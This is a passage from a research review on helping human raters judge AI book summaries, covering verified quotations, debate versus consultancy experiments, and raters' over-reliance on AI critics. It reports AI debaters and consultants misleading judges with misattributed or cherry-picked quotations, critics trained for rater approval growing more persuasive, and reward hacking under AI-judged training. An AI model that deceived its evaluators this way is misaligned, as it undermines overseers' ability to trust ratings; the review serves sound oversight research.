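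The unassisted raters missed 25 of the 60 flawed summaries, and the assisted raters missed 10. But the assisted raters also rejected 15 of the 36 accurate summaries. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character named Hope a victim of a curse. The raters accepted this criticism because the curse was aimed at her father, although Hope suffers under it too. In another case, the suggestions led raters to a real error that both other groups had missed. In the summary, one man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story the insult comes from his husband.

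The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assisted raters. The ground truth includes every error that the unassisted raters or the researchers settled on, so neither group could have a false alarm. The assisted raters also judged whole summaries, which usually gives less consistent results than judging single sentences. Still, their 15 mistaken rejections are a warning for book-length work, because these raters accepted wrong critiques even though they could have read the whole story in minutes.

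A test with books would be expensive but feasible. Ou and Lapata cite a cost of $200 to $250 per book for checking summaries, with ten hours of work in addition to reading the book. At that rate, 26 books would cost $5,200 to $6,500. Researchers could also start from *FABLES*, which published readers' verdicts on 3,158 claims about 26 books. They could ask people who have not read those books to judge the same claims with and without a critic, and compare the results with the readers' verdicts. They would need to obtain the books, because copyright kept the texts out of the release. The verdicts may also contain mistakes, since even people who have read a book struggle to judge its finer details consistently (*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, 2025).

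## Critiques that quote the source

Suppose a critic writes that Clara, a character in a novel, gives the mill to the workers, and quotes the sentence in which she signs the deed. If a program searches the novel and finds that sentence, the rater knows at least that the critic did not make up the quotation. A *verified quote* is a quotation that a program has matched word for word against the source.

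### How a program checks a quotation

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built such a tool for the experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. A judge who could not see the story chose between two answers to a question about it, after reading arguments from models that could. In debate, two models argued for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer and sometimes had to defend the wrong one.

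The models put special tags around their quotations. The program removed punctuation from each quotation and the story and put both in lower case. It marked the quotation as verified if the story contained it as one unbroken string, and as unverified otherwise. It skipped words in ordinary quotation marks without the tags, so these also counted as unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotes.

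AI judges sometimes believed quotations even when they were unverified. A developer could prevent this by deleting quotations that fail verification before the rater sees them, but then the rater could miss the deciding passage because of one miscopied word. Sending the quotation back for correction first is better. Khan and colleagues did this in some of their set-ups, where a second model pointed out unverified quotations and the debater revised its argument.

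To find out how much quoting matters, the researchers had the expert models present only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4 Turbo served as the experts and the judge. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both, so the arguments mainly helped the wrong side. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

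This suggests that a rater should perhaps see the quotation next to the disputed claim before reading the critic's commentary. But the test used only an AI judge and fairly short stories. A rater who knows nothing about a long novel may need the critic to explain who the characters in the quotation are.

### Why simple matching rejects honest quotations

*GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 1,915 questions and answers about Canadian federal law. The model that wrote the answers had to quote the statutes. It often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and left out the subparagraphs in between. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but the joined text does not appear anywhere as a single string, so a simple search would not find it and the quotation would look invented.

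The researchers therefore sorted quotations into six levels. The examples in this table come from an invented sentence in Clara's novel: "Clara took the pen, though her brother begged her to wait, and signed the mill over to the workers."

| Level | What the program finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The quotation occurs character for character | signed the mill over to the workers |
| Normalized | It matches once the program ignores spacing and marks for emphasis | The same words, with "mill" in italics |
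| Cleaned | It matches once the program also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | signed the mill over. |
| Assembled | Every fragment occurs word for word, but other text stands between them | Clara took the pen … and signed the mill over to the workers |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments occur | Clara took the pen … and sold the mill to her brother |
| Unsupported | None of the above | Clara sold the mill to her brother |

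They removed every question with a partial or unsupported quotation. The tool in the story experiments would also have rejected the assembled one.

Xu, Huo and colleagues trained a small model on the dataset and checked 344 quotations that it produced with the statute in view. They found that 69 percent were exact or normalized matches, and that 80 percent were traceable if cleaned and assembled quotations were included. Accepting only exact or normalized matches would have excluded about one in seven of the traceable quotations.

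Without the statute, 83 percent of the same model's quotations were unsupported, compared with 97 percent for the model it was based on. Larger models remember more text, but a critic should still have the source in view when it quotes, even if the source is a famous novel.

A program that accepts quotations assembled from fragments can pass one that reverses the source's meaning. If the source contains "Clara did not sell the mill", the program could pass "Clara did … sell the mill", because both fragments appear in the original sentence. Removing punctuation before matching carries a similar but smaller risk, because "She sold the mill?" then matches "She sold the mill." A developer can reduce both risks by showing the rater the full original sentence.

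Matching does catch invented quotations. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) describes a tool that profiles an expert from their public writings and talks. In eight runs, the matching step removed 41 of the 311 quotations a model had extracted, though some of the 41 may have been genuine quotations with small changes. Kassis also rebuilt three experts' profiles with and without the step. Two of 36 quotations were invented when the tool skipped matching, compared with none of 34 when it used matching, although it credited one of those 34 to the wrong source. Kassis prefers to call a matched quotation "attested" rather than "verified", because a match does not prove who said the words or whether the claim made about them is right.

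### What a match leaves open

If a quotation matches the source text, the rater knows that the words occur there, but still has to check whether the critic attributes them to the right place and speaker, whether they mean in context what they seem to mean in isolation, and whether they bear on the claim. These checks become more important as models improve. Khan and colleagues found that their stronger debaters used more verified quotes, while the weaker ones invented more. Their published transcripts show how a genuine quotation can still mislead.

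In one story, a boy called Eddie and his friend Teena go on a hike to look for uranium. A debater claimed that Eddie taught Teena about isotopes during the hike, and quoted Eddie's explanation. Eddie does give that explanation, but at dinner, after the hike. The opposing debater pointed this out, and the judge chose the right answer. A rater with a single critic would have had no warning. However, a program that finds the quotation in the text could also print the chapter and the neighboring lines, without relying on the critic.

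A misattributed quote led another judge to choose the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence. In the story, Paul and the narrator, both visitors to Earth, tell each other why they have come. Paul is researching a supply of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the line about tourists and said that Paul speaks it. The other debater correctly said that the narrator does, but kept repeating Paul's line about meat, which does not name its speaker either.

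Nine more words from the story would have shown who says the line about meat. Immediately before it come "What're you doing here on Earth?" and "I asked him." The narrator asks the question, so Paul answers it. The whole exchange is under 90 words, which would take about 40 seconds to read at the pace of OpenAI's book readers.

Quotations with the right speaker and place can still mislead. In a third story, Matilda searches a town for a man named Haron Gorka, and nobody there has heard of him. A consultant who had to defend the wrong answer quoted the post office worker and others to argue that Gorka was using a false name, but left out a line that makes clear he is a visitor from another star system. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor or simply a recluse, got no evidence for either, and leaned toward the wrong answer.

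An accurate quote can give a false impression, and how much more the rater needs to read depends on where the source corrects it. Suppose a summary of a novel correctly says that Clara gives the mill to the workers. A critic objects that she sells it to her brother, and quotes her from chapter 20: "I have sold the mill to my brother." Clara does say this to a banker, but she is lying to gain time.

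The rater needs only one more line to see that she was lying if the next sentence in the novel is "It was not true, but it would keep him away until spring". But if nothing contradicts her until she signs the deed in chapter 24, the rater would have to read about four more chapters, which in a 100,000-word novel with 30 chapters is roughly 13,000 words, or an hour and forty minutes of reading. A second quotation, from chapter 24, would correct the mistake in less than a minute, but a critic that missed the lie is unlikely to include it.

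The rater can't tell from a quotation whether the source corrects it elsewhere, or how far away the correction is. Printing the paragraphs before and after each quotation would help the rater identify the speaker and catch lies that the text exposes immediately, but not beliefs that the story overturns many chapters later.

Finally, a quotation may be genuine and in context but fail to support the claim. In a fourth story, Conners is upset with a colleague, Bridges. A consultant argued that a senator had scolded Conners because of Bridges, and quoted Conners complaining that Bridges got a senator's secretary drunk to obtain information. The judge asked twice for evidence that the senator had complained to Conners before the consultant admitted that this was an inference. The judge, who had read only the quoted parts of the story, correctly rejected the answer.

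That last problem is the easiest for a rater to spot because both the claim and the quotation are visible. Spotting the others requires text the rater does not have.

Some true critiques have no quotation to support them. One consultant argued, correctly, that an agency in a story did not use brain implants to prevent crime. When the judge asked for a passage that ruled out implants, the consultant could only list the methods the story mentions. A critic has the same difficulty disputing the claim that Clara studied in Edinburgh.

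Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment with human judges and could assign each more than one cause. In 67 percent of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 26 percent, the right answer was hard to show through quotations. In consultancies, 74 percent of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, because the consultant quoted only what seemed to help.

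### Earlier experiments with selected evidence

Researchers had studied selected quotations well before these experiments. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used passages from English exams for Chinese students. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentences most likely to convince a model that that answer was right. People then answered the questions from these sentences alone.

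On one set of exams, people saw an average of 3.3 sentences instead of the full passage's 18.2. With the best selection methods, they answered 73 percent of questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for people who had the full passage and 53 percent for people who had no text. People did about as well (74 percent) with sentences chosen by someone who was not arguing for any answer. A few sentences can therefore replace much of the reading, at least when the text is only about a page long.

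The same experiments also measured how far a single genuine sentence from the passage can mislead. Without any text, people chose a given wrong answer 16 percent of the time. When they saw one sentence that a program had selected to support that answer, they chose it 31 percent of the time. The right answer was easier to support, and a sentence selected for it raised how often people chose it from 53 to 75 percent.

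*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to answers from the web. The OpenAI model searched for pages and collected references with a quote command. The command worked only if the text occurred on the current page, so every reference was a verified quote. Raters judged the answers by these references without having to do their own research.

The researchers argued that judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and that raters agree more often about support. But they warned that this kind of training rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if other evidence points the other way. They also expected citations to make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on the answers too much.

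DeepMind's version, GopherCite, wrote an answer followed by a supporting quotation. After brief training, the model copied its quotations perfectly about 75 percent of the time. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) prevented the remaining copying errors by allowing the model to produce only text that occurred in the document once it began a quotation.

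Raters accepted an answer if it was a reasonable reply and the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. They accepted the best versions' answers to 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to about 90 and 80 percent.

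Two comparisons from the same project show that a quotation can match its source perfectly without supporting the claim. An earlier version of the system, which was given examples but not trained for the task, also had to quote word for word, yet only 21 percent of its answers to the explanatory questions passed. In the other comparison, Menick and colleagues showed raters correct answers to the factual questions with different pieces of evidence. 84 percent passed when the evidence was a paragraph chosen by a person, but only 3.5 percent passed when it was a random sentence from the right article. So raters were good at noticing when a quotation was unrelated to the claim.

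Nobody in this procedure routinely checked whether the quotation meant the same thing in context. The raters judged the quotation they saw, and so did the reward model, which did not receive the full document. A critic trained this way would learn to find passages that look convincing on their own, such as Clara's lie to the banker, which would earn full marks.

The DeepMind researchers also found that their model's answers were rarely true on a test built around common misconceptions, because a web page can support a false claim or describe a fictional world. This problem matters less for book summaries, because the rater only needs to know what happens in the book.

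### What quotations cost and what they save

A citation may not support the claim at all, and one that points to a whole page is less useful than a quotation. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2023 study of several AI search engines by Liu and colleagues. In that study, 74.5 percent of citations were accurate, but only 51.5 percent of the sentences that needed a citation had correct ones. In Worledge and colleagues' own tests, Google's Gemini, using a feature for double-checking its answers, properly cited 15 percent of its sentences. These figures describe systems from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do much better.

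Worledge and colleagues asked people to evaluate answers that ranged from bare extracts to free summaries with citations. The answers in between were made mostly of quotations, close paraphrases, or condensed versions that added nothing to the cited text. As the answers moved away from the words of the sources, people found them up to 200 percent more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and people took up to three times as long to check the cited information. A reader only has to check that the context does not change the meaning of an exact quotation, but for a paraphrase they also have to compare the wording with the source.

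Another experiment suggests that quoting need not make text worse. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to favor answers that repeated more text from Wikipedia. For one model, the share of 25-character strings that also occurred in Wikipedia rose from 35 to 55 percent. Automatic scores for fluency and similarity to a reference answer improved slightly.

This is weak evidence about what readers would think. The fluency score measures how predictable the text is to another language model, and text copied from Wikipedia is likely to be predictable. Because a 25-character string is only four or five words long, many matches do not show that Wikipedia supports the whole sentence.

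Losing fluency matters less for critiques than for answers, because a rater does not need a critique to read smoothly or to combine several sources. One sentence naming the flaw and one quotation are often enough. If the quotation and its surrounding lines come to 100 words, the rater can read them in 45 seconds. In fifteen minutes, the rater could read 20 such passages instead of six full pages. For a lie like Clara's, the quoted passage may be the wrong one, and the rater would need someone with access to the novel to look for the right one in chapter 24.

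## Two opposed critics and a judge who has not read the text

A critic that quotes Clara's lie to the banker has no reason to mention chapter 24, where she signs the mill over to the workers. A second critic assigned to defend the summary has a strong incentive to look for that page, because it wins the argument. The rater could then read both passages in about a minute and a half.

If the second critic searches the whole novel and finds nothing that contradicts the first critic's quotation, the rater also has some reason to believe that no such passage exists. The strength of that reason depends on how well the second critic searches.

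### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In their 2018 proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues tested a toy version with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and each named a digit, but only one named the right one. They then took turns showing the judge one pixel at a time. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9 percent of the pictures. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2 percent when they were random and 85.2 percent when the programs chose them.

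Much of this gain depended on making the liar name its digit in advance. When any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games, because the liar could switch digits partway through. A critic should likewise have to name one specific flaw at the start and stick to it.

Most of the lies that still worked claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could show only pixels in the digit's strokes, so an honest program could not point to the empty space where an 8 would have a line. A critic who says that a novel never mentions Edinburgh has the same problem, because there is no passage to quote.

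Irving and colleagues also designed a game for people that avoids this problem. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog and may say anything about it, but each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes the point. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when they played informally, but they ran no formal test. In the Edinburgh case, an opponent could refute the critic with one sentence from the novel. If a capable opponent can't produce one, the rater can tentatively accept the critique.

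### Stories that the judge cannot see

To test debate on real texts, researchers needed questions with known answers that nobody could find by skimming. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) published 6,737 multiple-choice questions of roughly this kind in *QuALITY*. They hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read a text of up to 6,000 words and write ten questions about it. For each question, five other people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. About half the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of these five people got them wrong but people with unlimited time agreed on the answer. Three new readers with unlimited time then answered each hard question, and their majority vote was right 89 percent of the time.

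The debate experiments mostly used the hard questions about old science-fiction stories of roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, or about 5,000 words. Readers thought only about a quarter of the hard questions required a third of the text or more, so many of them can probably be settled by a passage of manageable length. That makes them easier to debate with quotations than a question about the theme of a novel.

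In most of these experiments, the debaters had the story and the judge did not. AI safety researchers use this setup as a stand-in for a future model that is more capable than its supervisor. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that the barrier is artificial, because lacking a document is a different problem from lacking expertise. That is a fair objection to using the results as evidence about superhuman AI, but a rater with fifteen minutes for a novel does lack the document, or at least the time to read it, so the setup fits this case well. The main difference is length, since a 5,000-word story takes under forty minutes to read at the pace of OpenAI's book readers.

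### One assistant and five minutes

The first of these studies had no second expert. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic let people see the story but gave them only five minutes per four-choice question. Participants got 48.6 percent right on their own and 76.8 percent with a chat assistant that could see the story. The assistant alone got 59.2 percent, or 66.9 percent with the best prompting method, so people must have caught some of its mistakes.

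One participant said the most reliable method was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and check it in the story. Others searched the story for unusual words in the assistant's replies. They found the assistant less useful for questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to invent things.

The study had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one, an unusually fast reader who scored 89 percent without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the assistant. Raters of a new summary don't get that feedback. The most important limitation is that the assistant, though unreliable, wasn't trying to defend a wrong answer.

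### Arguments that added nothing

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had professional writers argue for a right and a wrong answer to the same question about a story. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some could look only at the story, some could also see the excerpts from both sides, and some could see the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

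The excerpts made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The researchers suspected this was because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other's case.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, in which new writers rebutted the existing arguments. They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8 percent of the time. Those who also read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

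### Debates that helped

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. The debaters were human, and 12 of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round. In consultancy, the lone expert had twice as much space and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

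Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and showed the judge less of the story, on average 3.5 percent (about 170 words) compared with 5.8 percent in consultancies. Although consultancies revealed more, consultants defending a wrong answer still deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a consultant needs a lot of evidence because nobody else checks their claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has the story fails to refute it.

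If the share stayed at 3.5 percent, a debate about a 100,000-word novel would reveal 3,500 words, which would take the rater almost half an hour to read. The share might well be lower for a novel, because the passage in which Clara signs the deed would be about as long as it would be in a short story. None of these experiments varied the length of the source enough to test this.

Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict, and could assign more than one:

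| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | does not apply |
| The honest side failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| The dishonest side played to a mistaken intuition of the judge | 24% | 29% |
| The judge decided after a single round | 8% | 25% |

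There were only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind, so a single case accounts for four percentage points. Still, the two largest figures suggest different remedies. A judge who hears from a lone consultant has to guess what the consultant is leaving out, which gets harder as the source gets longer. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side overlooked something in the story, which a more thorough critic could fix. A developer could fix the last problem by requiring at least two rounds before a verdict.

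The researchers ran the same experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no real difference between debate (78 percent) and consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and often repeated earlier quotations. An opponent is of little use if it doesn't find the passage that the first expert left out.

Khan and colleagues improved debates between AI models by making the models more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most convincing. The two sides could write at most 900 words in total over three rounds. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time in debate, 78 percent in consultancy and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. An AI judge also benefited but was less accurate in all three conditions, at 76 percent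 in debate, 54 percent in consultancy and 48 percent with no help.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, with AI models as the judges. Three of the sets, including *QuALITY*, involved a text hidden from the judge. On these, debate again beat consultancy, and it also beat answering without help except when the weakest model was the judge. But all the judges did best when they received the text. A developer whose AI judge can take in a whole novel should therefore provide it, but a human rater with fifteen minutes doesn't have time to read one.

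### Why the later results were better

Michael and colleagues name three ways their experiment differed from those of Parrish and colleagues: the debates could last as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the story.

Later results make the first two look less important. Khan and colleagues found that people judged finished transcripts as accurately as debates in which they could ask questions. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did no better after three rounds than after one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, showed an AI judge two consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. The benefit therefore seems to come more from seeing evidence for both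 answers than from the rebuttals.

That suggests the hidden story matters, as does what each study compared. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the judges who saw no arguments often still had excerpts chosen by two opposed writers, and those excerpts helped. They may be the most valuable part of a debate. If so, the studies largely agree that passages chosen by opposed experts help a judge who has not read the text, and that the experts' own prose adds little. None of these studies tested this directly by showing people only the two sets of quotations while hiding the story.

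The figures of 84 and 88 percent also don't show that debate works better than skimming, because the judges in those experiments had no text to skim. Most raters could search an electronic copy of the book. But a few minutes of skimming can reveal a good deal about a short story and far less about a novel, so for novels the experiments that hid the story are probably the better guide.

### Better experts, better or worse verdicts

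Khan and colleagues also compared experts of different persuasive ability, measured by how often the judge sided with them. The AI judge's accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. In debate, the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. Consultants mostly became better at defending wrong answers, perhaps because the models' training had made them bad at lying to begin with.

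Michael and colleagues' figures follow the same pattern. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy, though either change could be due to chance. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, which improved the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training it as a consultant brought no such improvement. Kenton and colleagues also found that better debaters helped, but only slightly.

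Training a critic on raters' approval makes it more persuasive, which may lead to worse ratings when there is only one critic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers finished systems, and treats a person who must accept or reject one model's answer as the judge in a consultancy. A rater with one critic is in much the same position.

Consultancy usually makes the expert defend the wrong answer half the time, which is unrealistic. Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the expert argued for the answer it believed. On the questions with a hidden text, it believed the right answer 88 percent of the time. AI judges were then more accurate with the lone expert than with a debate, because they usually followed the expert and it was usually right. But when the expert was wrong, the judges noticed far more often if it had an opponent.

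A developer with a very reliable critic might therefore get more accurate ratings overall by using it alone than by adding a second critic. But the remaining rating errors would come from the critic's own mistakes, and training would reward the summarizer for making the same mistakes.

### Debate studies of 2026

Several recent studies no longer hide a text from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and designed the experiment so that about half started with a false belief. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of right answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy brought no improvement. Someone who rates the summary of a prequel after reading the original trilogy may also start with a false belief,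 so it is encouraging that debate can correct one. But 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. In one version of the experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones would have to test each model.

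Jiang and colleagues let the two experts cooperate to find the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. On exam questions written by specialists, AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. When critics review a summary, the method could save the rater from reading disputes that the critics can settle themselves. But both critics may settle on the same mistake, and the rater would then see no dispute. The researchers also assume that the experts are generally honest, and a critic trained to win raters' approval may not be.

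*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a training method, with an AI model as the judge. The judge's accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training on an AI model's ratings, but with debate it stayed near its peak for many more training steps. It is still an open question whether this also holds for tasks without checkable answers, such as judging a summary of an unread book.

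### Debating a summary claim by claim

In the story experiments, the judge chose between two answers and knew that one of them was right. A summary contains many claims, and none is paired with an alternative. If one critic says that Clara sells the mill to her brother and the other says that she gives it to the workers, both could be wrong, because she might lease it to a neighbor.

A developer can solve this by having the critics debate whether a claim is true. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which a critic contests one proposed answer that the judge can see, though that judge also sees the whole problem. A model would first split a book summary into claims. One critic would then point out a flaw in a claim and quote the book, and the other would defend the claim with another quotation. The rater would say how likely the claim is to be true.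 Some claims would still be hard to judge true or false, such as a statement that Clara gives the mill away when she keeps a small share.

Debating every claim takes too long for a hurried rater. At the pace of OpenAI's book readers, a 900-word transcript like those in Khan and colleagues' experiments takes almost seven minutes to read. Reading one transcript for each claim in a 20-claim summary would take about two and a quarter hours. That is much less than the twelve hours it takes to read a book, but in fifteen minutes the rater could judge only two claims. If each side could show only one 100-word passage per claim, the rater could judge ten in that time.

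Debating only the claims that the first critic disputes would take the rater less time. If it disputes three, the rater needs about twenty minutes to read the full transcripts. But then nobody examines a false claim that the first critic misses, because the second critic is defending the summary and has no reason to mention it.

Even with 88 percent accuracy, a rater who judges 20 claims would get all of them right only about 8 percent of the time, if the verdicts are independent. If 19 of the claims are true and one is false, the rater would reject more than two true claims on average and catch the false one 88 percent of the time, so most of the rejected claims would be true. In the experiments, each answer was equally likely to be right, so judges had no reason to favor either side. A rater who knows that most claims in a summary are true should demand stronger evidence before rejecting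 one.

Raters could also leave doubtful claims open. When Khan and colleagues counted only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75 percent confident, 65 percent of the verdicts remained, and 94 percent of those were right. At those rates, a rater would settle 13 of the 20 claims with less than one mistake on average and pass the other seven to someone who can open the book. This works only if raters' confidence is a reliable guide to their accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time.

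Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, much like the reward model in ordinary training, and using it in place of human judges for most training debates.

### Claims about the whole book

Debate could in theory help even with a claim that no single passage can settle, such as that most of the novel is about Clara's quarrel with her brother. Irving and colleagues describe a method for checking a large count by repeatedly cutting it in half. For the novel, the defender might say that 200 of its 333 pages deal with the quarrel, 110 in the first half and 90 in the second. If the total is too high, at least one of these numbers must be too high. The critic picks that half, the defender splits it again, and after nine steps they disagree about a single page, which the rater can read in a little over two minutes.

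In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved how little a judge has to inspect in debates of this general kind. In one version, the first debater writes out every step of a computation, the second points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge has to read at most three bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, which is 23 bits for a million steps.

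The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that every step is clearly right or wrong. Claims about a novel may not be that clear. If Clara spends a page repairing a loom that her brother broke, two careful readers may disagree about whether the page is about the siblings' quarrel. The defender could count every such page, and the final dispute might then be over a page that the rater can't clearly judge either.

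## Whether raters check the evidence or follow the critic

Critiques, quotations and debates all let the rater copy the critic's verdict without looking at the evidence. If the critic is usually right, copying will even improve the ratings, but the developer is then paying a rater to repeat the critic's conclusion.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the critic's verdict when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means ignoring its verdict or evidence when it is right. Suppose a summary correctly says that Clara gives the mill to the workers. A rater who marks it down because the critic wrongly disputes this is over-relying on the critic. Now suppose the summary wrongly says that she sells the mill, and the critic quotes the page where she signs it over to the workers. A rater who dismisses this critique is under-relying on the critic.

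### How to tell help from deference

Because average accuracy cannot distinguish raters who check the evidence from raters who copy the assistant, researchers compare assisted with unassisted accuracy separately on items where the assistant is right and items where it is wrong. Both kinds of rater improve with assistance when the assistant is right, but only those who copy it get worse when it is wrong.

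Suppose a rater judges 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false. The assistant gives the right verdict on all but ten of the false claims, which it calls true.

| | Claims | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 90 | 67 | 88 |
| Assistant is wrong | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| All claims | 100 | 74 | 89 |
| False claims only | 20 | 14 | 11 |

Average accuracy rises from 74 to 89 percent, but the rater catches three fewer false claims than before. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this decline.

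Adding raters would make the problem worse. If five unassisted raters each have a 70 percent chance of catching one of the ten claims that fool the assistant, and they judge independently, a majority will catch it 84 percent of the time. If the assistant lowers each rater's chance to 10 percent, a majority will catch it less than 1 percent of the time.

The test is less informative for raters who catch almost no errors without help. Someone who has not read a novel may accept every plausible claim about it, including the false ones. Copying the critic blindly can't lower that rater's detection of errors. Over-reliance would still show up on the true claims that the critic wrongly disputes, because an unassisted rater would have accepted most of those.

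### An article, three paragraphs or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help. They recruited 162 people online to judge AI-written answers about three articles on protecting threatened animals. Each article had five answers, which gave the location of the study, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. A model wrote the wrong answers to be plausible, and one of the researchers edited them to match the right ones in format and detail.

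One group could open and search the full article, and the other two could not. The second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program chose because their words best matched the answer. The third group saw an explanation from a model, described in the instructions as a different AI that checks the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
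| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People who saw the explanations missed about three in five wrong answers, and were just as confident in their judgments as the other groups. A developer who compared only speed and average accuracy might still choose the explanations, because they were fastest and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

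Raters who saw the explanations trusted the answers more than the other raters did, but they did not trust the explanations more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs. A developer who asks raters how much they trust the critic could therefore miss the problem.

The result probably overstates the danger of an ordinary critic. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. It therefore worked more like a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer than a critic who looks for flaws.

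People who saw the three paragraphs accepted fewer right answers than people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that participants tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. In a book summary, the same tendency would penalize true claims whose support the search program failed to find.

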